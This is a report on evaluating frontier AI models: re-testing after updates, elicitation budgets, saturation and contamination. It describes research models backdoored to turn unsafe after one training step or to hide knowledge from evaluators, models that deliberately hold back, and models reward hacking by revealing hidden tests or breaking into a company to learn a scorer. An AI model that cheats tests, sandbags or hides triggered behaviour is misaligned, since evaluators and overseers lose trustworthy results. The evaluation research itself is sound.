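*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that passing every safety test cannot guarantee that a small, harmless update to a model will have a small effect. Two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still behave quite differently after a single step of further training.

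Two networks that behave identically can behave differently after the same training. For example, networks P and Q each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. P's weights are 1 and 1, and Q's are 10 and 0.1, so both leave every input unchanged and no question can distinguish them. Each network is then trained for one step on an example in which the input 1 should give 2, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Training changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. P's weights both become 1.1, so it now multiplies its input by 1.21. Q's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so it multiplies its input by about 11.

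The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. Part of a network computes *W₂W₁x*, where *x* is the input and *W₁* and *W₂* are matrices of weights. Bakman and colleagues replace *W₁* with *AW₁* and *W₂* with *W₂A⁻¹*, where *A* is any invertible matrix. *A⁻¹* and *A* cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but the next training step has a different effect. If the network has enough spare weights, someone can choose *A* so that one step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. Even unlimited questioning before that step would not reveal this. The number of forbidden answers someone can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

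They then tried to produce such models in practice, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They trained each model to behave well at first but badly after one further training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The altered Llama gave safe responses to 95% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, before that step and to under 9% after it. The altered Mistral fell from 95% to 4%, while an unaltered Llama stayed at 97%. In another experiment, they trained the models to withhold facts about fictitious authors. The altered versions revealed none of the facts before the step and all of them after it, so an evaluator who had concluded that they lacked the knowledge would have been wrong.

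Bakman and colleagues built the fault in on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. The trigger was fairly specific. When the single step used school mathematics problems instead, the altered Llama still responded safely to 92% of the AdvBench requests. The method failed altogether with a much smaller step size.

It is also unclear what the experiments imply for frontier models, which are far larger. Bakman and colleagues found that a model with more trainable weights could hide more, but they showed this by varying the size of an add-on to the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, not by testing larger models. Frontier models also go through many training steps after a typical checkpoint, and nobody has shown whether a hidden fault would survive them. The theorem establishes that good answers before an update cannot prove good behaviour after it, but it is not known how often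 a model that answers well before an update behaves badly afterwards without anyone intending it.

Evaluators should therefore test the version produced by the last update. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators could also run some typical updates and test the results. This would catch some fragile models, but the mathematics result shows that a trial update on the wrong data can fail to reveal the fault.

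### If models learn while people use them

Today's testing depends on developers freezing a model's weights. Evaluators test the model and write a report, and users then get the same weights until the next release. A model that learned continually would have no fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months it differs from the assistant that evaluators tested, although nobody has released a new version.

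Such a model could become more dangerous without anyone attacking it. Conversations with security researchers might teach it more about exploiting software. It might also learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and so refuse less and less. When a chatbot looks up stored notes about a user instead, a developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

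Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. Evaluators could avoid that by testing a copy with learning switched off. But if the test took three weeks, the result would apply to a version three weeks old.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-testing it automatically if it passes the limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. It is hard to choose what the limit should measure. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that one training step can change behaviour drastically, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee safety. A limit on changes in behaviour would catch only changes in the behaviours that someone measures. In January 2026 the initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale and was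 probably still some way off.

### When to test again

Even when a model's weights are frozen, someone has to decide when an old result no longer holds. Of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all but three (Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's) covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. Developers and regulators mainly use four triggers for re-evaluation: elapsed time, training compute, measured ability and material change.

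**Elapsed time.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Under METR's template, which draws mainly on the Code, a developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

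Evaluations on a fixed schedule miss any changes that happen between them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would grow 2.4-fold in six months. But shorter intervals can make the evaluations worse. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months, and the company found that teams were rushing to meet the schedule when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic said the extra time had improved one round that finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months.

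**Training compute.** Anthropic's October 2024 policy also required a comprehensive assessment when *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing, so three times the computing with algorithms three times as efficient makes a ninefold increase. METR's template uses a twofold increase as one trigger for quick, partly automated tests. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can plan for it. But it would miss changes that need little or no training compute. A new tool or system prompt uses none, an update like GPT-4o's needs little compared with the original training run, and removing safety training can cost less than $200.

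**Measured ability.** Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Measuring ability comes closer to what matters, but it works only if the tests can register the improvement. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI says this hid a large difference in ability. The wording also lets Anthropic decide what counts as significant.

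**Material change.** METR's template calls for a full assessment before release and whenever the model's abilities, tendencies, configuration or available tools change materially. Changes in the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk also call for one. This is the broadest trigger, and the only one likely to catch a change in the world, such as cheaper computing. But somebody has to notice the change and recognise that it matters. OpenAI knew it had changed GPT-4o but did not see the problem, and a developer may never learn about a scaffold that a criminal group keeps to itself.

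The six-month rule in METR's template has exceptions that weaken it. A developer can skip the review if the model's abilities, tendencies and permitted uses have not changed, even if attackers have become more skilled. It can also skip the review if it will release a more capable model within a month, although people may keep using the old one.

The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

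Each trigger misses some changes, so a developer needs several. Quick automated tests after every change to the weights, prompt or tools would catch large shifts. A full assessment on a fixed schedule would catch gradual ones and make someone check again for changes in the outside world.

### How many runs it takes to notice a change

Quick tests have a serious weakness: they can easily miss changes in rare behaviour. Suppose the old version of a model disables a monitoring tool in 1% of runs and the new version does so in 2%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

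*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per version and 4,600 in all. An evaluator who cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which needs about 1,800 per version.

If the rate of harmful behaviour rose from 1% to 2% between versions, 100 runs of the new version would show no harmful behaviour about 13% of the time. Yet if people gave the model a million such tasks a day, that change would mean 10,000 more harmful runs daily. To detect a change from 0.1% to 0.2%, the evaluator would need about 23,500 runs per version. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the evaluator repeats 20 scenarios 115 times each, the 2,300 runs contain less information than 2,300 different scenarios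 would.

Evaluators need fewer runs if they choose situations that provoke the behaviour more often. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, for example, takes only about 200 runs per version. But a version that behaves worse under provocation may not behave worse in ordinary use, so these tests give less direct evidence about ordinary use. A developer that reports "no significant change" should at least say how large a change its test could have detected.

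### What an assessment should record

Assessors can help readers judge whether a result still applies by recording the conditions at the time of the assessment and what would make the result out of date. For a test of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, the record might look like this.

| What to record | Example | When the result expires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint of 3 March, identical to the released version | The developer deploys different weights |
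| Surroundings | System prompt 12, web search on, memory off, filters off | The developer adds a tool or turns on memory |
| Test method | Scaffold, token budget, 400 runs | Someone gets clearly better results from the same model |
| Assumptions about the world | Novices without a laboratory; DNA suppliers screen orders | Screening lapses, or novices gain access to a laboratory |
| Threshold | The company's policy as of 1 March | The company redefines the threshold |
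| Next review | 1 September | The date passes |

The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one weight changed. An outside tester with access to the weights could then check that the tested and released versions match. If outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's servers, they would still have to trust the developer or an auditor.

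Developers change their capability thresholds as well as their models. Anthropic revised the definition of at least one of its capability thresholds in April, May and July 2026. A statement from March that a model was "below the threshold" may therefore refer to a definition that the company no longer uses.

Labels can also make it unclear which model a result applies to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has notes on its coverage of unreleased models and calls one model only "Model 2". Readers can apply the findings about Model 2 to a later product only if the company says which product, if any, it became.

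## Finding out what the model can do at its best

Once evaluators have decided which version of a model to test, they try to get the best performance they can out of it. They call this *elicitation*. It covers anything that improves a finished model's results, from better prompts to a new scaffold like Project Naptime's. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid underestimating models.

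### Six ways to get more out of a model

To find out whether a model can break into a practice server, evaluators first need a version that will try. OpenAI's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, calls for a version that hardly ever refuses in tests of dangerous abilities. Such a version can differ from the released model in unintended ways, so evaluators should check that the two score about the same on harmless tasks.

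The next step is to write the prompt, which tells the model what to achieve, which tools it has and how evaluators will score the result. A model that misreads the task will fail for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability, and trying several prompts takes hours rather than weeks. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) adds that the prompt should ideally state the budget too, since anyone would work differently with a week than with a day. It is unclear how much difference stating the budget makes in practice.

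On its own, a language model can only write text. Tools let it run commands on the server and read the output, and the scaffold repeats this cycle until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A good scaffold can take engineers weeks to build, and it also introduces its own faults. If a tool crashes halfway through, the final score looks the same as if the model had been incapable.

Evaluators then set the token budget. A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the budget limits how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. Budgets are large partly because they usually include text that the model rereads. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of its own history at each of 200 steps uses 10 million tokens, but writes only a small fraction of them. A larger budget gives the model more room to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. A single run is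 often cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. The total cost grows quickly with many tasks and repeats.

Evaluators can also let the model try again, either from scratch or by submitting a new answer within the same attempt. This multiplies the cost of the evaluation, and a real attacker might not be able to try as often.

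The last and usually most expensive option is to train the model further, for instance on records of successful break-ins. Training can correct bad habits such as giving up early. It can also teach the model things it did not know, and the evaluators are then measuring what somebody could turn the model into. They should measure this if attackers will have the weights, and OpenAI's framework mentions further training for that case. The result is less relevant if people can use the model only through a company's servers and cannot train it there.

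A score that is still rising when the evaluators stop is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Once the score has levelled off, more of the same effort won't help, though a different tool or prompt still might. OpenAI's framework therefore treats every one-time result as a lower bound and commits the company to watching for new techniques.

### How scores change with the budget

The most systematic evidence comes from a study that McFadyen and colleagues published in June 2026. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real software. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) of expert questions from many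 fields. In HealthBench, a judge model grades medical answers against criteria that doctors wrote.

The researchers added existing AISI data from two cyber tests: a set of 71 short hacking exercises, run on ten models, and The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, run on five. The study covers twelve models in total, the newest of which is the second checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

They used three simple techniques. First, they raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per attempt on the main benchmarks. The cyber tests had allowed 50 million for the exercises and up to 100 million for the network. Second, they used *context compaction*, which replaced the older part of the model's context with a summary written by the model whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model continue past the amount of text it can read at once. Third, they let the model resubmit its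 answer up to 999 times, but ended the attempt if a judge model found that three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

Each of the six models made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the model was told only that each answer it submitted had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right.

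| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budgets (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

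The two gains overlap because resubmitting also uses tokens, so they can't be added together. Scores on the software benchmarks hardly changed with the larger budget because testers already run those benchmarks with large budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure isn't very reliable, because it comes from only twelve problems, each worth more than eight points, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

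Performance levelled off most clearly on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens and a limit about 600 times larger added almost nothing. Resubmitting answers helped, but 90% of that gain came within three submissions. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models had reached the limit of their medical knowledge, the judge failed to recognise better answers, or the scaffold was poorly suited to the task.

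On other tests, most models had not reached their limit. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at the largest budget. Of the other two, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

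Knowing why attempts ended also helps. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself, and few ran out of tokens. More tokens alone would probably have made little difference on those benchmarks, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have helped.

The same number of tokens can be used for one long attempt or ten short ones. On average, ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each did better on all five benchmarks, if one success in ten was enough. The advantage was 19 points on HLE and 28 on HealthBench, but under 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a model needs a long run to make progress. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the tokens were split across ten attempts.

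Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, often only with large budgets. Comparing generations at a small fixed budget can therefore hide much of the progress between them.

### Task horizons and tokens

A *task horizon* expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Evaluators record how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, then find the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need ten minutes or a day to complete such a task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

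METR's current set has 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cyber security and reasoning, along with five research engineering problems and 66 small software actions that take under a minute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Leaving out the people who failed probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

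Tasks that take people longer also take a model more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises. It found a power law, with the number of tokens proportional to *h*ᵇ, where *h* is the human time and *b* is a fixed exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes people twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

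AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. This growth is steeper than an exponent of 1 allows, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute but gets about 1,000 times as many tokens. The rule would fit better if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens. It is safer to use the rule only for rough orders of magnitude.

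A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert time. At this rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task that would take an expert more than about an hour and 40 minutes, however capable the model was.

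In AISI's hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had a budget of more than 10 million tokens. The budget also changed AISI's estimates of the best models' 80% horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. That horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the 2-hour estimate may have reflected the budget more than the models' ability.

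The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would make it double about every 2.9 months. A forecaster who relied on the smaller budget would expect a given ability to arrive later than it actually would.

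However, evaluators have a practical reason to use small budgets. METR quotes an AISI explanation that, without the 2.5 million cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. If models solve nearly every task in the set, there are few failures from which to estimate their limit. The 14-hour estimate is therefore probably less certain than the 2-hour one.

Researchers disagree about how fast the horizon grows when little computing is spent. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) predicts that it will at first rise roughly in proportion to the computing spent, then level off. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that for some models the early rise looks much steeper, as the fifth power of computing or faster. At the fifth power, doubling a small budget would lengthen the horizon 32-fold. He was judging by eye from a chart, but if he is even partly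 right, a test with a small computing budget can miss most of what a model can do.

### Trying twenty times

If a model has probability *p* of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At $10 per attempt, they would cost $200. An ability that looks negligible in a single attempt may therefore be useful to someone who can afford many.

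The formula fails if the 5% is an average over very different tasks. Suppose a model always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95. It succeeds in 5% of attempts, but after 20 attempts at each task it has solved only 5. If it instead has a 10% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance on the rest, it will solve about 44 tasks on average after 20 attempts at each. Evaluators should therefore repeat each task and count how many the model solves, instead of putting an average into the formula.

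Giving a model more tries can raise its score substantially. METR's review cites an older result from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries per problem and over 30% with a million. The problems must have varied in how hard they were for AlphaCode, because if they had all been equally hard, a million tries would have solved practically all of them.

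In a real attack, a failed attempt can also prevent further attempts. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out for good. The chance of getting in within 20 attempts then falls from 64% to about 21%. A criminal can avoid this problem by practising on a private copy of the same software, unless the attack requires probing a live network.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. A hacker can see when a password works or a program releases its data, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, cannot tell which it is. Picking one at random gives a 5% chance of success, and testing them all could take months and require materials the novice may not have. In many cyber tests, evaluators can reasonably score the best of 20 attempts. In biology, they should usually score the attempt the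 person would choose, unless the threat model includes a way to check.

### Giving the model too much help

Elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be for any real user, most obviously when testers tell the model whether its answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on HLE added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Someone with a question that nobody has answered cannot get such feedback. In programming or hacking, the computer often provides it automatically, so it is fair to include it in those tests. McFadyen and colleagues also removed HLE's multiple-choice questions, since a model that can keep guessing will eventually reach the right option.

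Even in the condition without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a correct submission counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A real patient or laboratory worker would have to act on a single answer. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench.

Experts who help a model perform at its best may do part of the task themselves, and this is hard to spot. An engineer who builds a scaffold while looking at the model's failures may include a hint that solves the task. A biologist who writes the prompt may supply the insight that a novice lacks. Evaluators can guard against the first problem by developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and testing on another. They can address the second by having the prompts written by someone with the same training the attacker is assumed to have.

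These results are still useful to a developer planning ahead because they show what the model can do with that help, but they don't establish what a particular attacker could do today.

### Choosing a budget for the attacker

How much elicitation evaluators should do depends on the actor in the threat model. A novice with an ordinary subscription will use default settings and perhaps a published scaffold. A criminal group can spend thousands of dollars on computing and can tell whether it got into a network. A state could also use its own specialists and, if it had the weights, train the model further. For a model acting on its own inside the company that built it, the relevant budget is the computing it could use there. In its framework, OpenAI aims for the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which is a sensible default when evaluators don't know which actor to expect.

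Evaluators who test at several budgets can estimate what several of these actors could do. Results at low budgets show what becomes available to the many people with little money, while results at high budgets show what a few well-funded groups could do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If the example followed that pattern, each of the roughly 4.6 doublings between 2 and 50 million tokens would add between 5 and 6 points.

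AISI and Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests, suggest choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at very small budgets, which produce hardly any successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but it may not show the model at its best. Suppose a $5 run succeeds 10% of the time and a $20 run succeeds 25% of the time. Each success costs an average of $50 with $5 runs and $80 with $20 runs. An attacker who expects only one chance would still choose the $20 run, so evaluators looking for the limit of a model's ability should also test larger budgets than the most economical one.

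As prices fall, poorer actors can also afford results that once required a large budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one general test index has been falling about 73-fold a year. The estimate is rough, and another way of averaging the data gives 27-fold, but either rate is fast enough that a result at a large budget is an early warning of what a small budget could soon achieve.

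Ruiloba Portilla found that using more tokens brought diminishing returns, and eventually a plateau, for models from every period, although newer models could generally make good use of more tokens.

### Old models in published studies

People who judge AI risk also rely on academic papers, many of which tested outdated models or did not draw out the models' full abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested named language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. For each paper whose model had a score on Epoch AI's capability index, it compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time.

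The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in early 2026.

The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers say when the testing took place. When a paper gave no usable date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place about 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52 points. The typical paper was behind the frontier under every assumption they tried.

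Papers also often omit the settings used in their tests. Among papers with readable full text, only 21% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and under 6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to them. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, so a reader could easily take "AI cannot do this" from a test of an old, cheap model without tools.

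To illustrate how such choices might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. They apply nine downgrades, including a weaker model, no reasoning and no tools, and end at 9.9%. This is closer to a thought experiment than a measurement, because only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model. The estimate also multiplies the effects of the steps together, which assumes that they don't interact.

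The audit is a good reason to check which model the researchers used, and how they used it, before citing an academic paper as evidence that current models lack a dangerous ability. It does not show that any paper's conclusion would change with a better model, and it does not cover the tests that developers and government institutes run on new models before release.

### Signs of under-elicitation, and what to disclose

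The clearest sign that a test has understated what a model can do is a score that is still rising at the largest budget. Other signs are visible only in the records of individual runs, which AISI reads for its agent tests, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. The model may refuse, misunderstand the answer format or call a tool that doesn't work. It may stop with most of its budget unused, or run out of tokens just after finding the right approach. If a small change to the prompt raises the score a lot, further changes would probably raise it more.

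A newer model that does worse than its predecessor on a task should also prompt a closer look, but the drop doesn't prove that something went wrong. AISI found such drops on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even as average scores rose. A model that deliberately holds back may show none of these signs.

Readers can judge the elicitation only if evaluators describe it, but evaluators often don't. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, including developers' own reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit, 56% no number of attempts per task and 46% no number of submissions per attempt.

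Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and estimate that its three core items would take about two sentences: the exact model, whether reasoning was on, and how broad a claim the authors are making. That would be enough for many academic papers. For a catastrophic-risk evaluation, a report should also give:

- how often the tested version refused;
- the prompts, tools and scaffold, or a description if publishing them would help attackers;
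- the token budget, whether it counts rereading, and any limits on time, steps or money;
- the number of attempts and submissions, and the rule for counting a success;
- any feedback, hints or expert help the model received;
- any further training, and roughly how much staff time went into elicitation;
- scores at several budgets, with the share of runs that ended because they hit a limit;
- the actor whose resources the evaluators were trying to match.

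## Checking whether a test score means what it seems to

A test score can mislead even when evaluators have drawn out a model's best performance and recorded how they did it. The test may be too easy to tell current models apart, or its answers may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have cheated, or behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

### Saturation

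A test is *saturated* when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules anything out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Models have outscored human experts on some written biology tests.

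AISI ran into this problem in May 2026 with its suite of hacking exercises. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with AISI's low token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it.

AISI therefore could not put an upper bound on either model's ability. If a model's success rate is still near 100% on the longest tasks, the data don't show where it starts to fall, so the 80% horizon could be 15 hours or 150. The lower end is also less certain than a perfect score suggests, because a model that could solve only 61% of tasks of this length would still solve six out of six about one time in twenty.

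A saturated test can no longer rule out risk, because even models that could not help with a real attack now pass it. Suppose that 99% of the models able to help would pass a test, and that at first only 10% of other models pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about ten. A few years later, 95% of the other models pass as well because developers have trained them on similar questions, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Frontier models no longer fail the test, although a failure would still be reassuring.

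The error usually makes the newest models look too weak, because even a much better model can gain only the last few points over its predecessor. This undermines comparisons with an older model that the developer already considers safe. If both score 98%, the new model could be slightly better or much better. The obvious signs are scores bunched near the maximum and error bars with no meaningful upper end.

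Evaluators can write harder tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of turning flaws into attacks, so the test can still measure improvement. AISI is building new practice networks and adding active defences, which makes its tests harder and more realistic. In biology, harder tests can be less relevant to the threat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, an OpenAI test of whether a model can invent new methods for predicting things such as protein stability. It should take longer to saturate than a set of written questions, but it is unclear what score would mean that a model could help someone make a weapon.

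### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. It happens easily because people discuss public tests and post solutions online, where developers collect text for training. A contaminated test overstates how well the model would handle a new problem.

A test score that reflects memorised answers doesn't necessarily overstate the danger. If a model has memorised a working attack on an old software flaw, it can pass the attack on to a criminal whose target never fixed the flaw. But the score would be a poor guide to whether the model could attack a flaw that nobody has written about. Evaluators need to decide which of these abilities matters in their threat model before they discard a contaminated result.

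Evaluators usually detect contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already encountered the historical vulnerabilities used in the test, so it built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, June to August 2026.

A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder or because the old ones contaminated its training data. An older model can help distinguish these explanations if its training ended before either set of questions appeared. Suppose the new model solves 90% of the old questions and 60% of the new ones, while the older model solves 50% and 45%. The older model's 5-point drop suggests that the new questions are only slightly harder, so contamination probably explains much of the new model's 30-point drop.

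Evaluators can also keep their questions private. The security company Gray Swan does this for the tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, a model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public, so no model could have had access to them.

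If a model got 15 of the 21 results right, it would score 71%, but with so few results its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 86%. Results from the same laboratory may also resemble one another, which would widen the range.

Private tests have other weaknesses. Outsiders can't check them for badly written questions or errors in the answer key. An unpublished question may still be a close variation on a published one. When an outside tester runs a private test through a developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the tester has to trust it not to train on them.

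### Cheating

A model cheats on a test when it meets the scoring criteria without doing the intended task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Developers train many models by rewarding them whenever they pass an automatic check, which can teach a model to pass the check by any method that works.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR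 considered neither figure reliable.

The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one. AISI calculates from METR's results that the software horizon has been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes about 19 months, so the choice of how to score cheating changed the estimate by as much as 19 months of AI progress would.

When a model cheats on a test task, counting the result as a success can overstate its ability, because it didn't use the skill being tested, while counting it as a failure can understate its ability, because it may have been able to do the task without cheating and just found a quicker way. If there is time, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again.

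A model that cheats by extracting hidden files from the test software also shows that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. This skill matters for cyber attacks and loss of control, even if the task was about something else. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mostly to have been trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Evaluators who delete cheating runs from their data may lose their best evidence of this ability.

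Testers also have to notice when a model cheats, which both human readers and AI judges can miss in a long record. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in ordinary command-line tasks so that a program can check automatically whether the model used one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but it can't count the use of loopholes that the test's designer didn't know about.

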